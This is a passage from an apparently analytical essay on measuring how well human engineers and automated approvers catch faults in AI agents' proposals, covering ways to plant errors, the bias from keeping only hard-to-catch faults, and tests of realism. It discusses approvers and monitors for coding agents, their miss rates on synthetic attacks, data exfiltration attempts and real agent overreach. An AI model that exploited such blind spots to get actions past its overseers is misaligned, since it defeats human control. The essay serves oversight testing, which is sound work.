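The check for invalid errors removed very few because its criteria were easy to meet. A fresh session of the same model confirmed only that the altered text didn't point out its own error and didn't just repeat a limitation already acknowledged in the paper. To check for easy errors, the model first judged whether each error was too easy, then searched the altered paper for it. Xi and colleagues dropped any error that the model found. This check removed 93% of GPT-5's errors and 61% of Gemini's. Because this is adversarial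 selection, the remaining errors are not a representative sample of what the models wrote.

Two machine learning researchers examined 58 errors from the final set and agreed that 57 were valid. This is higher than the 78% in *FormalRx*, but the experts there judged the insertion step, whereas these errors had already passed several filters.

Changing one passage can make another false, so Xi and colleagues also had the model list every part of the paper that the error affected. The shop would need a similar list for its answer key.

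### Adapting recorded failures

A model that invents a mistake has to rely on its own idea of what mistakes look like. A shop that keeps records of failed proposals can start from mistakes that agents have really made. Yu and colleagues, whose definition of a decisive error came up earlier, built a collection called CORRECT-Error in this way. Their method has three stages:

1. Collect a large number of successful runs, and a smaller number of failed runs in which experts have marked the step that went wrong.
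2. Match each successful run to the most similar failure, judging by the task and by how the agents interacted. A model then plans the change, choosing where in the successful run the same kind of error could occur and how to adapt it.
3. Have the model that produced the successful run write the wrong step, so that its wording and format fit the steps around it.

Suppose an agent investigated slow searches in the shop's catalogue last spring. It read a log from the wrong day, blamed a disk and proposed replacing it. An engineer later marked reading the wrong day's log as the decisive error. The software would match this failure with the successful checkout run, because both agents had to find a cause in a log. The planning model would pick the step where the checkout agent read the correct day's log. The agent's own model would rewrite that step with entries from the previous week. The later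 steps would have to change to fit, so that the proposal ended in a database restart.

The engineer on duty would see much the same stale-log proposal as one written from a list of fault types, but the testers would have evidence that an agent had once made this mistake. They could also match the mix of planted faults to the records. If a third of the recorded failures involve old evidence, a third of the planted faults can too.

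Yu and colleagues used the method to produce over 2,000 faulty runs on tasks in mathematics, science, planning and answering questions from several documents. This took more than three billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, or about 1.5 million per faulty run. They expected the method to work because agents with the same roles and tools tend to fail in similar ways. In an existing collection of failed runs, over 80% had at least one close counterpart. In a blind test, expert labelers often mistook the generated runs for real failures.

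Even so, the adapted errors sometimes did no damage, so Yu and colleagues had to separate the runs in which the error changed the final answer from those in which it didn't. A task on the same subject may not have the conditions that led to the original mistake. The search agent's mistake was serious because the old log showed a disk fault. If last week's checkout log shows nothing unusual, an agent that reads it will probably look elsewhere.

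Labelling the original failures takes the most work. Experts labelling Zhang and colleagues' collection spent over 30 hours on fewer than 200 runs and disagreed on more than half of them. A small shop may have only 20 usable failures. It could turn them into 200 planted faults by making ten versions of each, but an engineer who knows to check log dates would catch all ten versions of one failure. The 200 results would therefore carry less information than 200 independent ones.

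### Reversing real repairs

Reversing a past repair puts the original error back. The difference between the versions before and after the repair shows exactly what was wrong, so no expert has to locate the fault. For example, the shop's rollback procedure might once have lacked a pause in payments, until some customers paid twice and an engineer added the step. Removing that step produces the fourth of the faulty proposals described at the start.

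Reversing a recorded repair produces only one fault, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, used reversed repairs to train a model that can write bugs into correct files it has never seen. They started with more than 134,000 recorded repairs to open-source programs and discarded incomplete or trivial changes, such as those that mostly affected comments or formatting. From the rest they selected 13,407 repairs from 688 projects. They reversed each one and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to turn the correct file into the faulty one.

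In a second version, the small model first describes the change in plain language, and another model carries it out. Chen and colleagues presented the description to that model as an ordinary request for a code change, so that its own biases about bugs wouldn't influence the result. In both versions, a bug counted only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. With up to five attempts per file, the direct version produced a usable bug for 72.6% of the files, and the version with a description did so for 94.0%.

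Chen and colleagues also measured how varied the bugs were. If *p*ₖ is the share of a file's usable bugs that belong to type *k*, the variety is the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

Entropy is 0 bits if every bug is the same type and 2 bits if four types are equally common. After 200 attempts per file, the directly trained model averaged 2.06 bits. A larger general model, which Chen and colleagues simply told to insert bugs, averaged 1.22 bits, equivalent to a little over two equally common types. Only 62% of the larger model's usable bugs were distinct, compared with 88% for the trained model.

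Testers can't get the same variety just by making a model choose its words more randomly. When Chen and colleagues tried six randomness settings on the trained model, variety peaked a little above the middle of the range, while the share of usable bugs fell from 69% at the lowest setting to 23% at the highest. Training on more projects helped more. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, variety was higher when they came from 100 projects instead of five.

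Most shops don't have 13,407 repaired proposals, but they may have a few dozen cases in which an engineer edited the agent's plan before approving it. A general model could use these as patterns. But each edit corrects an error that an engineer noticed, so faults made by reversing the edits will tend to be the kinds engineers already catch, and the catch rate will look too high. Repairs made after an outage have the opposite bias, because they correct errors that got past the approver. Shops would do better to keep the two kinds of repair separate and report a catch rate for each.

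### Waiting for honest mistakes

All the faults so far came from deliberately spoiling a correct proposal or from a record of something that had already gone wrong. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) instead collected software bugs that an agent introduced by accident. In a method they call FeatAdd, they gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 a working program and asked it to come up with a new feature and add it without breaking anything. They then ran the program's existing tests and, if any failed, kept the changed program as a buggy one. In one example, the agent added a feature for counting tokens, changed several files, and broke a test in an apparently unrelated part of the program.

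For comparison, Sonwane and colleagues also told the same agent to put bugs into programs on purpose, a method they call BugInstruct.

The bugs from FeatAdd are unintentional in the sense that the task never mentioned bugs. But they don't arise quite as they would in ordinary development because, according to the paper, the agent kept changing the code until a test failed. Some of the bugs may therefore come from more tinkering than a developer would normally do. A failed test also doesn't always indicate a mistake, since a new feature can change the behaviour that an old test checks for.

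The shop could do this by simulating its checkout outage and asking the usual operations agent to fix it many times, with small variations. Most of the proposals would be right. Occasionally the agent would propose rolling back the shopping cart instead of checkout, because both services received a release that day. It might also make a mistake that nobody had thought to list, such as proposing to roll checkout back two versions instead of one. The testers would save the faulty proposals and show them to engineers later. Because the testers know about these unplanted errors, they can use them in a catch trial just as they would use planted faults.

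The drawback is that few runs produce a faulty proposal. If the agent gets 95% of the simulated outages right, the testers need about 1,000 runs to collect 50 faulty proposals, and they have to check all 1,000 to find them. Sonwane and colleagues point out that their method may stop working as models improve and no longer break things. When Chen and colleagues tried FeatAdd, it seldom produced a usable bug, and it used 2.29 million tokens for each one, about 130 times as many as their own direct method.

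Harder outages or a weaker model would produce more errors. But an engineer's success at catching a weaker model's mistakes may not predict how well they would catch those of the agent the shop uses.

Honest mistakes are also harder to label than inserted ones, because nobody has recorded where the error is and experts often disagree about it.

### Which bugs are most like real ones?

Sonwane and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that telling a model to put a bug into existing code gives the least realistic results. For the most realistic results, Sonwane and colleagues favour bugs that an agent introduces by accident while adding a feature, while Chen and colleagues favour reversed repairs.

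The main argument for using accidental bugs is that they are more varied. Sonwane and colleagues used a model to sort bugs into types and found that FeatAdd's bugs were spread more evenly than those from deliberate methods, in proportions similar to those of bugs made by people. Most BugInstruct bugs were either errors in keeping track of a program's state or code that accidentally alters shared data. However, the instructions for deliberate bugs had suggested much the same kinds of faults, so the narrow range may be due more to the wording of the instructions than to the bugs being deliberate.

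The results on difficulty and size support the opposite conclusion. The table shows how often three models repaired each kind of bug with the same set of tools. SWE-smith is an earlier collection of bugs, made largely by altering or rewriting individual functions, and SWE-bench Verified is a standard set of real bugs.

| Source of the bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Average size of the change | Files changed |
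|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% | 394 tokens | 1.2 |
| SWE-smith (deliberate) | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% | 598 tokens | 1.2 |
| BugInstruct (deliberate) | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% | 435 tokens | 1.3 |
| FeatAdd (unintended) | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% | 4,376 tokens | 4.2 |

The difficulty of FeatAdd counts against its realism, although Sonwane and colleagues consider it a strength and it may well be one for training. For each of the three models, at least one set of deliberate bugs is closer in difficulty to the real bugs than FeatAdd is. GPT-4o did worse on the deliberate bugs in BugInstruct than on the accidental ones in FeatAdd. The changes in FeatAdd are also about eleven times as large as those in the real set, partly because each one contains an entire new feature.

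Sonwane and colleagues also argue from training results that accidental bugs, such as those from FeatAdd, are more like real ones. They took a model already trained to repair bugs and trained it further on solutions to FeatAdd bugs, which raised its score on real bugs from 49.9% to 51.9%. Solutions to BugInstruct bugs brought no improvement. But extra training on bugs from human-made changes raised the score only to 50.7%, and these bugs should have helped most if the benefit came from resemblance to human bugs.

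Chen and colleagues measured realism by having three software engineers compare each artificial bug with a real one from the same part of the same program. Each engineer chose the bug they would be more likely to meet in practice, and the majority choice counted. If the artificial bugs were as believable as the real ones, they would be chosen about half the time.

| How the bug arose | Chosen over the real bug | Share that four models repaired |
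|---|---|---|
| Real bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | – | 70–97% |
| A model changed code to insert an issue | Well below the rate for rewritten code | 36–80% |
| A model rewrote a piece of code from scratch | 51.8% at best | 25–73% |
| An agent added a feature (FeatAdd) | High, in the researchers' words | 38–62% |
| Reversed repairs, direct | 55.9% | 32–48% |
| Reversed repairs, described first | 61.2% | 17–37% |

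Reversed repairs did well here, but a score of 61% is odd if taken literally, because an artificial bug can't be more real than a real one. Perhaps the engineers chose the bug that looked more typical. They also saw a report with each bug, and a model had written the reports for the artificial ones, which may have made those cases clearer. This affects the comparison with real bugs more than the comparison between methods.

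The table also gives some support for using accidental bugs. When a model rewrites code from scratch, any bugs it introduces are accidental, and engineers found such bugs more believable than inserted ones. Chen and colleagues describe FeatAdd as highly realistic, and their main objection is that it rarely produces a bug.

They didn't find FeatAdd bugs especially hard, either. When the same model wrote both kinds, two of the four repairing models did slightly better on FeatAdd bugs than on inserted ones, one did slightly worse, and only one did much worse. All the FeatAdd percentages are whole multiples of one twenty-ninth, so this comparison may include as few as 29 FeatAdd bugs. Reversed repairs were the hardest to fix, so they were again the furthest from the real set in difficulty.

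Chen and colleagues have the better evidence about what people find believable, and their method takes far fewer resources. But both comparisons use the wrong standard for the shop, because they test whether artificial bugs resemble the ones in a standard set of repaired open-source code, most of which people wrote. The engineer on duty has to catch an operations agent's mistakes, which may be quite different. A mistake that the shop's own agent makes on a realistic simulated outage is more or less a natural error already. Honest mistakes are therefore the best source for an approval test whenever the shop has the resources to collect them, even if software engineers would find a reversed repair more typical.

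### What each method costs

The shop can combine methods. A few dozen honest mistakes show roughly which types of fault occur, but they are too few to measure the catch rate for every type precisely. A model can then write a few hundred more faults of those types, in roughly the same proportions. Value swaps take little effort to make, so the shop can add them as a separate check on whether engineers read the command. If engineers catch the honest mistakes much less often than the model-written versions of the same types, the model-written ones are too easy and the shop shouldn't rely on them.

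The judgments in the last column are tentative because most of the evidence comes from computer programs and mathematics, not from proposals that a person had to approve.

| Method | Control over the fault | Labelling effort | Resemblance to natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping one value | Complete: testers choose the value and its replacement | Very low, apart from checking that the swap does harm | Low when the explanation no longer matches the command |
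| Asking a model for an error | High with a list of types, lower when the model breaks a claim | Moderate: the model records the error, but people must check a sample | Uncertain: depends on the model's idea of a mistake |
| Adapting recorded failures | Moderate: the records limit the choice | High at first, because experts must mark the wrong step in each original | Probably good for failures like those on record |
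| Reversing repairs | High for a single repair, low with a trained model | Low where repairs are plentiful, because each one shows the error | Good for bugs in code, untested for agents' proposals |
| Waiting for honest mistakes | Very low | Highest: people must find and explain every error | Best, if the agent and the tasks match ordinary work |

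## What changes when only hard-to-notice faults are kept

Once a model has written a few hundred faulty proposals, the testers will probably find many of them too easy to catch. If engineers reject nearly every all-regions rollback, each new one takes up their time and reveals little. The obvious remedy is adversarial selection, in which testers first show every faulty proposal to a reviewer and keep only those the reviewer approves. *FLAWS* did something similar when it dropped every error that the model could find again. This makes the test harder, but it also changes what the result measures.

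### Ordinary errors and worst cases

If the shop wants to know how often its engineers miss the agent's errors, it needs a representative sample, in which each type of fault is about as common as in ordinary work. Suppose the agent submits 1,000 proposals a year, 50 of them faulty, and engineers catch 60% of the faulty ones. Then 20 get through. A manager who relied on a 37.5% catch rate from a test with unusually hard-to-notice faults would expect about 31, and might pay for a second approver the shop doesn't need.

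The shop may also want to know how badly its engineers do against the hardest faults a tester can find. A representative sample is a poor way to find out because it contains few rare faults. If one fault in 200 is of a certain type, a sample of 50 will contain none of that type 78% of the time. Yet that one fault might charge thousands of customers twice and do more damage than the other 199 together. The engineers' average result is also a poor guide to how they would do against an attacker, who can choose which fault to use.

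OpenAI used both kinds of sample to test an automated approver for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that the company's traffic contains too few of the rare, dangerous situations. They therefore measured usability on real requests, of which the approver accepted 99.1%, and safety on constructed cases, where it denied 90.3% of those involving overreach. Using each sample for a different measurement seems right, but the 90.3% can't be used to calculate how many dangerous actions get through in ordinary work, because the constructed cases weren't chosen to match the ordinary mix.

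A worst-case test is limited to the worst faults the testers managed to produce. If engineers catch 90% of them, the engineers may be very good, or the testers may not have searched hard enough.

### How selection lowers the catch rate

Suppose the testers have 100 planted faults. Engineers catch each of 50 easy faults with probability 0.9 and each of 50 hard faults with probability 0.3, so the mean catch rate is 60%. One engineer now screens all 100, and the testers keep only the faults that this engineer misses. On average that leaves 5 easy faults and 35 hard ones. When the testers show these 40 to other engineers, the expected catch rate is

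(5 × 0.9 + 35 × 0.3) ÷ 40 = 37.5%.

The engineers are as careful as before, and only the set of faults has changed. If the shop introduced screening between one year's test and the next, the fall from 60% to 37.5% would look like a sharp drop in attention.

More generally, let *m* be the mean catch probability across the faults and *v* its variance, a measure of how much the faults differ in difficulty. If the screening reviewer finds the same faults hard as the approvers do, the mean after screening is

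*m* − *v* ÷ (1 − *m*).

In the example *v* is 0.09, which gives 0.6 − 0.09 ÷ 0.4 = 0.375. If engineers caught each fault with probability 0.6, *v* would be zero. The screening engineer would still miss about 40 faults, but only by chance, and other engineers would catch 60% of those.

The table applies other rules to the same 100 faults, assuming that separate reviews are independent.

| Faults kept | Easy faults left | Hard faults left | Mean catch rate |
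|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50 | 50 | 60% |
| Caught by one reviewer | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Missed in at least one of three reviews | 14 | 49 | 43% |
| Missed by one reviewer | 5 | 35 | 37.5% |
| Missed by two reviewers | 0.5 | 24.5 | 31% |

The second row shows how large the bias can be in a collection of errors that somebody has already caught, such as the ones engineers fixed before approving a plan.

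Screening also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 planted faults are actually harmless, and a good reviewer approves 90% of the harmless ones but misses only 5% of the 95 real ones. About 4.5 harmless proposals and 4.75 real faults then survive, so nearly half of the "hardest" set isn't faulty. Something similar happened in *RTLReviewBench*, where 6 of the 120 supposedly buggy chip designs turned out to be sound and accounted for half of the apparent misses. Its later "Hard" split was chosen by what the tested models got wrong, and is meant as a target for future models, not as an unbiased estimate of the tested models' performance. A better screening reviewer misses fewer real faults, so mislabelled proposals make up a larger share of what is left, and testers need to recheck it more carefully.

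### Hard for a model or hard for a person?

Having engineers screen hundreds of proposals is expensive, so testers will be tempted to use a model instead. If they do, the calculation above no longer holds, because it depends on the reviewer and the approvers finding the same faults hard to notice.

Take the same 100 faults, but suppose that the screening model is weak where people are strong. It catches 30% of the faults that engineers find easy and 90% of those they find hard. The faults it misses are mostly ones that engineers find easy: 35 easy and 5 hard. Engineers would catch 82.5% of them, so screening would have made the test easier. If the model's difficulties had no connection with the engineers', the catch rate would stay at 60%. In general the mean after screening is

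*m* − cov(*c*, *s*) ÷ (1 − *s̄*),

where *c* is the engineers' probability of catching a fault, *s* is the model's, *s̄* is the model's average, and the covariance is positive when both tend to find the same faults hard. Software engineers met the same problem when they combined methods of finding bugs. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the benefit depends on how good each method is and also on the dependence between them.

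Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of filtering when all the reviewers are models. They used 18 models, one at a time, to filter the easy questions out of four test sets on language and common sense. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process. Then they tested all the models on the remaining questions.

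Filtering with stronger models generally lowered all the models' scores, so models find some of the same questions hard. On one set, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model did the filtering. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when the filter was based on the same underlying model. The filters also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators had disagreed. The models are very old now, but the shop would have the same problem if it screened faults with its own automated approver and then compared that approver with the engineers. If the approver always gives the same answer to the same proposal, it would catch none of the surviving faults, because the screening would have removed every fault it could catch.

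There is little evidence on whether people and models struggle with the same faulty proposals. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands overall but only 6 of the 116 (about 5%) that an automated approver had let through, which suggests some overlap. The shop could check its own case with little effort by showing engineers a sample of both the faults the model caught and the faults it missed.

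### OpenAI's inserted bugs

The best-known early use of adversarial selection on faults in AI-written work is in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The people who rated ChatGPT's answers for training were overlooking mistakes. To help them, the researchers trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to write criticisms of code. They needed code with known bugs to train and test it.

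The researchers paid contractors to edit ChatGPT's answers and insert subtle bugs. The contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then ran a critic model on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once. The researchers didn't enforce this rule strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also replaced the critic twice during the project, so contractors tested their bugs on different models at different times.

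If reviews were independent, the rule would have only a moderate effect. In the example with 100 faults, about 62 would survive and the catch rate would fall from 60% to 43%. The real effect could have been larger, because the contractors could change what they wrote in response to the critic. A formula for choosing among existing faults doesn't cover this, since testers who revise faults until a reviewer misses them are creating new ones.

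For comparison, McAleese and colleagues collected natural bugs from ordinary ChatGPT answers that a rater had scored low and found a clear problem in. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. But the researchers note that the natural bugs had "already [been] caught by a person once". That set was therefore also selected, but toward bugs that people can notice, so the difference between the two sets can't show how much harder inserted bugs are to catch than natural bugs in general.

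The critic's apparent advantage varied considerably with the set of bugs. Contractors who compared criticisms without knowing their source preferred the model's to a person's more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, but 63% of the time on natural ones. The critic had an extra advantage on inserted bugs because most of its training data came from the same process. The researchers found that one version had learned to leave out many types of error that were rarer among the inserted bugs. Engineers who get feedback only on very hard planted faults might similarly start to neglect ordinary ones, though the study didn't test this on people.

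When models are used for screening, even closely related ones can miss different faults if they were trained for different tasks. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues listed the mismatch between inserted bugs and natural errors as a key limitation of their work. They suggested that models trained to insert bugs might produce ones closer to an assistant's usual mistakes, an approach several later bug-writing projects took.

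### Later tests at OpenAI

OpenAI's next code reviewer after CriticGPT had to work on whole projects instead of short answers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment. One test of the new reviewer used problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of them even with a small computing budget, and it did better on code written by people than on code written by Codex.

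That test resembles the second row of the table, since it includes only problems that people had already caught. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which means the test can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real. It also leaves out the errors that both the earlier reviewer and the people missed, and those may be the ones that matter most.

Some of OpenAI's safety reports now give results from both selected and representative samples. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe response to about 18% of the harassment cases in a set built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly. On conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of turns would be marked as potentially breaking its harassment policy. The 18% figure is some 300 times higher than that estimate, but difficulty accounts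 for only part of the gap, because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment.

The same report shows that real cases aren't always harder or easier than constructed ones. OpenAI tested a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by coding agents. It caught 100% and 99.1% of the cases in two constructed sets, and 97.6% in a set of 21 real records that staff had labelled as serious. On 63 real records that staff considered borderline, it gave the "serious" rating only 69% of the time. Whether the cases were clear or borderline mattered far more here than whether they were real.

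Tests built from selected faults also go out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of adversarial prompts designed to defeat earlier models, and notes that those models are therefore expected to score lower. If the shop replaces its automated approver and tests the new one on faults that the old one missed, the new one will look better even if it is no better overall. A fair comparison requires faults chosen without regard to whether either approver catches them.

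### Anthropic's 7% miss rate

Anthropic warned plainly about this in August 2026, when it made an automated approver the default for many users of Claude Code. In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the approver, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the approver again with a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

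The strengthened approver caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. At these rates, about six attacks in every hundred moved from missed to caught and about two moved the other way. Chance alone would have moved roughly equal numbers in each direction, so the improvement looks real. A selected set is well suited to this before-and-after comparison, as long as some of the attacks stay hidden from the people making the changes.

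But Anthropic warned that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks were built to find where the approver fails and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

The miss rate in ordinary work is not necessarily lower than 7%, because a test set designed to be hard in one respect can be easy in others. According to results Anthropic published, an earlier version of the approver missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the company, but 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overreach like this could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but even 9% is above 5.7%.

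The 52 real cases weren't a representative sample either. Anthropic knew about them because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overreach that nobody noticed is missing. If the unnoticed cases are also harder for the approver, its miss rate on all overreach is above 17%.

### Keeping the easy faults

The shop doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of test, as long as its testers keep the faults that they would otherwise throw away. In the example with 100 faults, the screening engineer caught 60 and missed 40. The testers can put most of their effort into the 40 and still show approvers a random sample of the 60. Approvers would catch about 37.5% of the first group and 75% of the second, so the rate for the original set is

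0.4 × 37.5% + 0.6 × 75% = 60%.

The testers can then report a result of 37.5% on faults that one reviewer missed and 60% on everything the model wrote.

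## What "realistic" means and how it is tested

A 60% catch rate on everything the model wrote is still only a result for planted faults. It applies to the agent's own mistakes only if the planted faults are realistic, and researchers use that word for at least four different claims:

- people can't tell planted faults from natural errors
- the fault mix is the same in both
- every type of natural error appears among the planted faults
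- approvers catch both equally often

The shop mainly cares about the last claim, but testing it directly requires a supply of natural errors that somebody has already found and labeled. Few organisations have one, so researchers tend to test one of the other claims and hope that the catch rate carries over.

### Four claims that can come apart

Suppose the shop knew about every error its agent makes. Of these, 40% involve the wrong service, 30% rest on out-of-date evidence (usually an old log, sometimes an old dashboard), 20% leave out the pause in payments, and 10% cover too many regions. Engineers catch 80% of the wrong-service errors, 30% of those with out-of-date evidence, 50% of the missing pauses, and 90% of the rollbacks that cover too many regions. Overall, they catch 60% of the errors.

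Each set of planted faults in this table satisfies one of the four claims and fails the other three.

| Planted faults | Claim that holds | Catch rate | Why the other claims fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only old-log fixes, in the agent's usual style | People can't tell them from natural errors | 30% | There is one type of fault, and it is a hard one |
| The natural mix, but each explanation still describes the correct plan | Same fault mix | 90% | The explanations contradict the commands, and no fault involves an old dashboard |
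| Every type and variety, but 60% out-of-date evidence and only 10% wrong service, each with an odd extra paragraph | Every natural type appears | 45% | The mix is wrong and the extra paragraph is a giveaway |
| Half old-log fixes and half all-regions rollbacks, in a layout the agent never uses | Equal catch rates | 60% | Two types are missing and the layout is a giveaway |

A mix that matched in every detail would include every natural type, but in practice testers count broad types. The set with the natural mix has the right share of out-of-date evidence but no old dashboards, so a shop that used it would not learn whether its engineers notice one.

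Equal catch rates can also be a coincidence, as they are in the last row. If the engineers started checking the date on every piece of evidence and caught 80% of those errors instead of 30%, their catch rate would rise to 75% on natural errors but 85% on the planted set.

### Measuring the distance between two sets

Statisticians have a standard measure of how much two sets like these differ. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of planted faults that are of kind *x*, and *N*(*x*) the share of natural errors that are. The total variation distance is

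*D* = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)|.

*D* is 0 if the two sets have the same share of each type and 1 if they have no types in common. When only the four broad types are counted, the planted set with 60% out-of-date evidence and 10% wrong service has 30 points too much of one type and 30 points too little of another, so *D* = ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the total excess always equals the total shortfall, and *D* is the total excess.

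The distance limits how well anyone can tell the two sets apart. Imagine a judge who looks at one faulty proposal at a time and calls it planted or natural. Let *A* be the proposals that the judge calls planted. The judge's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of planted faults judged correctly and the share of natural errors judged correctly, is

½ [*P*(*A*) + 1 − *N*(*A*)] = ½ + ½ [*P*(*A*) − *N*(*A*)].

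A judge does best by calling a proposal planted whenever its kind is more common among the planted faults than among the natural errors. *P*(*A*) − *N*(*A*) then equals the total excess, *D*, so the best possible balanced accuracy is ½ + *D*/2. In the example, this judge calls everything with out-of-date evidence planted and everything else natural, and is right about 60% of the planted faults and 70% of the natural errors. The balanced accuracy is therefore 65%.

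The same distance limits how far the catch rates can differ. If an engineer rejects a proposal of kind *x* with probability *c*(*x*), then

planted catch rate − natural catch rate = Σ *c*(*x*) [*P*(*x*) − *N*(*x*)].

Because *c*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the engineer rejects everything that is too common in the planted set and approves everything that is too rare in it. The sum then equals *D*. The same argument works in the other direction, so the two catch rates can differ by at most *D*. In the example they differ by 15 points, half the maximum.

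If testers could show that *D* was 0.05, they could apply a catch rate to natural errors with a margin of five percentage points. This works only if *x* records everything that affects whether the engineer notices the fault. In the planted set with the natural mix, the distance based on broad types is zero, yet the catch rates are 90% and 60%, because the types don't record whether the explanation contradicts the command. If *x* included that, the distance would be at least 0.30.

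Recording more detail can only increase *D*, but testers can't solve the problem by recording everything. Almost every proposal has its own wording, so if they compared complete texts, the planted and natural sets would not overlap and *D* would be 1. They have to choose which details matter or find a good judge.

### Why fooling people proves little

A judge with balanced accuracy *b* shows that *D* is at least |2*b* − 1|. *D* could still be large if a judge does no better than chance, because a better judge might succeed.

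Each fix in the set that contains only old-log fixes looks like something the agent would write, so people who judge them one by one, without knowing how common such fixes are among the agent's natural errors, can only guess. But at most 30% of those natural errors are old-log fixes, so *D* is at least 0.70. A judge who knew this would call every old-log fix planted and everything else natural, and would be right at least 85% of the time.

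The best-known blind test of this kind for agents' errors comes from the work on CORRECT-Error, the collection made by adapting recorded failures. Yu and colleagues gave expert labelers an equal mix of synthetic and genuine failures without saying which was which. The labelers judged 47.1% of the synthetic failures to be genuine, and only 42.3% of the genuine ones. Their balanced accuracy was 47.6%, slightly worse than chance. This shows only that these labelers couldn't distinguish the two kinds. Yu and colleagues' conclusion, that their errors are effectively indistinguishable from real ones, is broader. The result implies that *D* is at least 0.05 but sets no upper limit on it.

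The paper's figures also conflict with each other. It mentions four labelers, who spent over 120 hours on the task, but then reports that at least two out of five judged 94.4% of the synthetic failures genuine. An appendix adds that 52.9% of the synthetic failures fooled every labeler. If there were five labelers and each judged every failure, they must have called synthetic failures genuine at least

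0.529 × 1 + 0.415 × 0.4 ≈ 70%

of the time, and with four labelers the minimum would be higher still. Neither fits with 47.1%. Since 47.1 and 52.9 add up to exactly 100, somebody may have confused a figure with its complement. The difference matters. If the labelers really called 70% of synthetic failures genuine but only 42.3% of genuine ones, they could tell the two apart quite well and simply had the labels the wrong way round. *D* would then be at least 0.27.

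Even a perfect judge would need a large sample to show that planted faults resemble natural ones. Suppose the judge sees 100 of each and scores exactly 50%. The margin of error on that score is about seven points either way, which doubles to about 14 points for the distance between the two kinds of fault. Approvers' catch rates for planted and natural faults could therefore still differ by about 14 points.

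Zhao and colleagues were more careful about a similar result. For one of the two sets they made for CatchBench, they changed values in real agent runs, and their checks found no signs of tampering. They still recorded the outcome as undetermined, because they hadn't shown that the checks were powerful enough to detect tampering. The shop could address the same problem by mixing some deliberately clumsy faults into its blind test. If the judges miss those too, their failure to spot the better ones is very weak evidence that the better ones are realistic.

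A program may also find signs that people overlook. CatchBench includes lists of capabilities given to agents, including some they didn't need. In one of its six sources, the capability the task required always came first. A rule based only on list position found all 510 unnecessary capabilities with no false alarms.

It still helps if people can't tell that a fault was planted, because an engineer who suspects a test may check more carefully than usual or reject the proposal on suspicion alone. To avoid suspicion, planted faults have to blend in with the whole approval queue, most of which is correct. The CORRECT-Error labelers saw only failures, so their results don't show whether a synthetic failure would stand out among successful runs.

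### A fairer comparison

A blind test is more informative if the planted and natural faults come from the same tasks, because the judges then can't use the subject matter to tell them apart. *Tricky²* (Granger, Khati and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with computer programs. It started with 3,043 faulty programs that people had submitted to programming competitions, and 1,361 corrected ones. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and a smaller open model, each added one bug to every program. One task in the resulting benchmark is to decide whether a program's errors came from a person, a model or both.

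People wrote most of the code in every version, so a judge has to look for the bug or for traces of the edit. But like the earlier comparisons of bugs, the benchmark compares bugs that models planted with mistakes that people made, not with models' accidental mistakes. Granger and colleagues agree that those would be more realistic, but they say nobody can collect enough because records rarely show which code a model wrote. They checked only that the altered programs were valid code, so some planted bugs may be harmless.

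The shop has an advantage here because it knows which proposals its agent wrote. It could collect the agent's unintended mistakes from simulated checkout outages and plant faults in correct proposals for the same outages. Judges would then see the same services, regions and card provider in both sets. They should first practise on labeled examples so they know what to look for.

### Do embeddings reflect the error or the task?

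Expert judging takes a lot of time, so *AEGIS* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared planted and real failures automatically. A model created the 9,533 planted failures by adding errors to successful runs by teams of agents. The errors belong to 14 types that other researchers had identified in more than 150 real failures.

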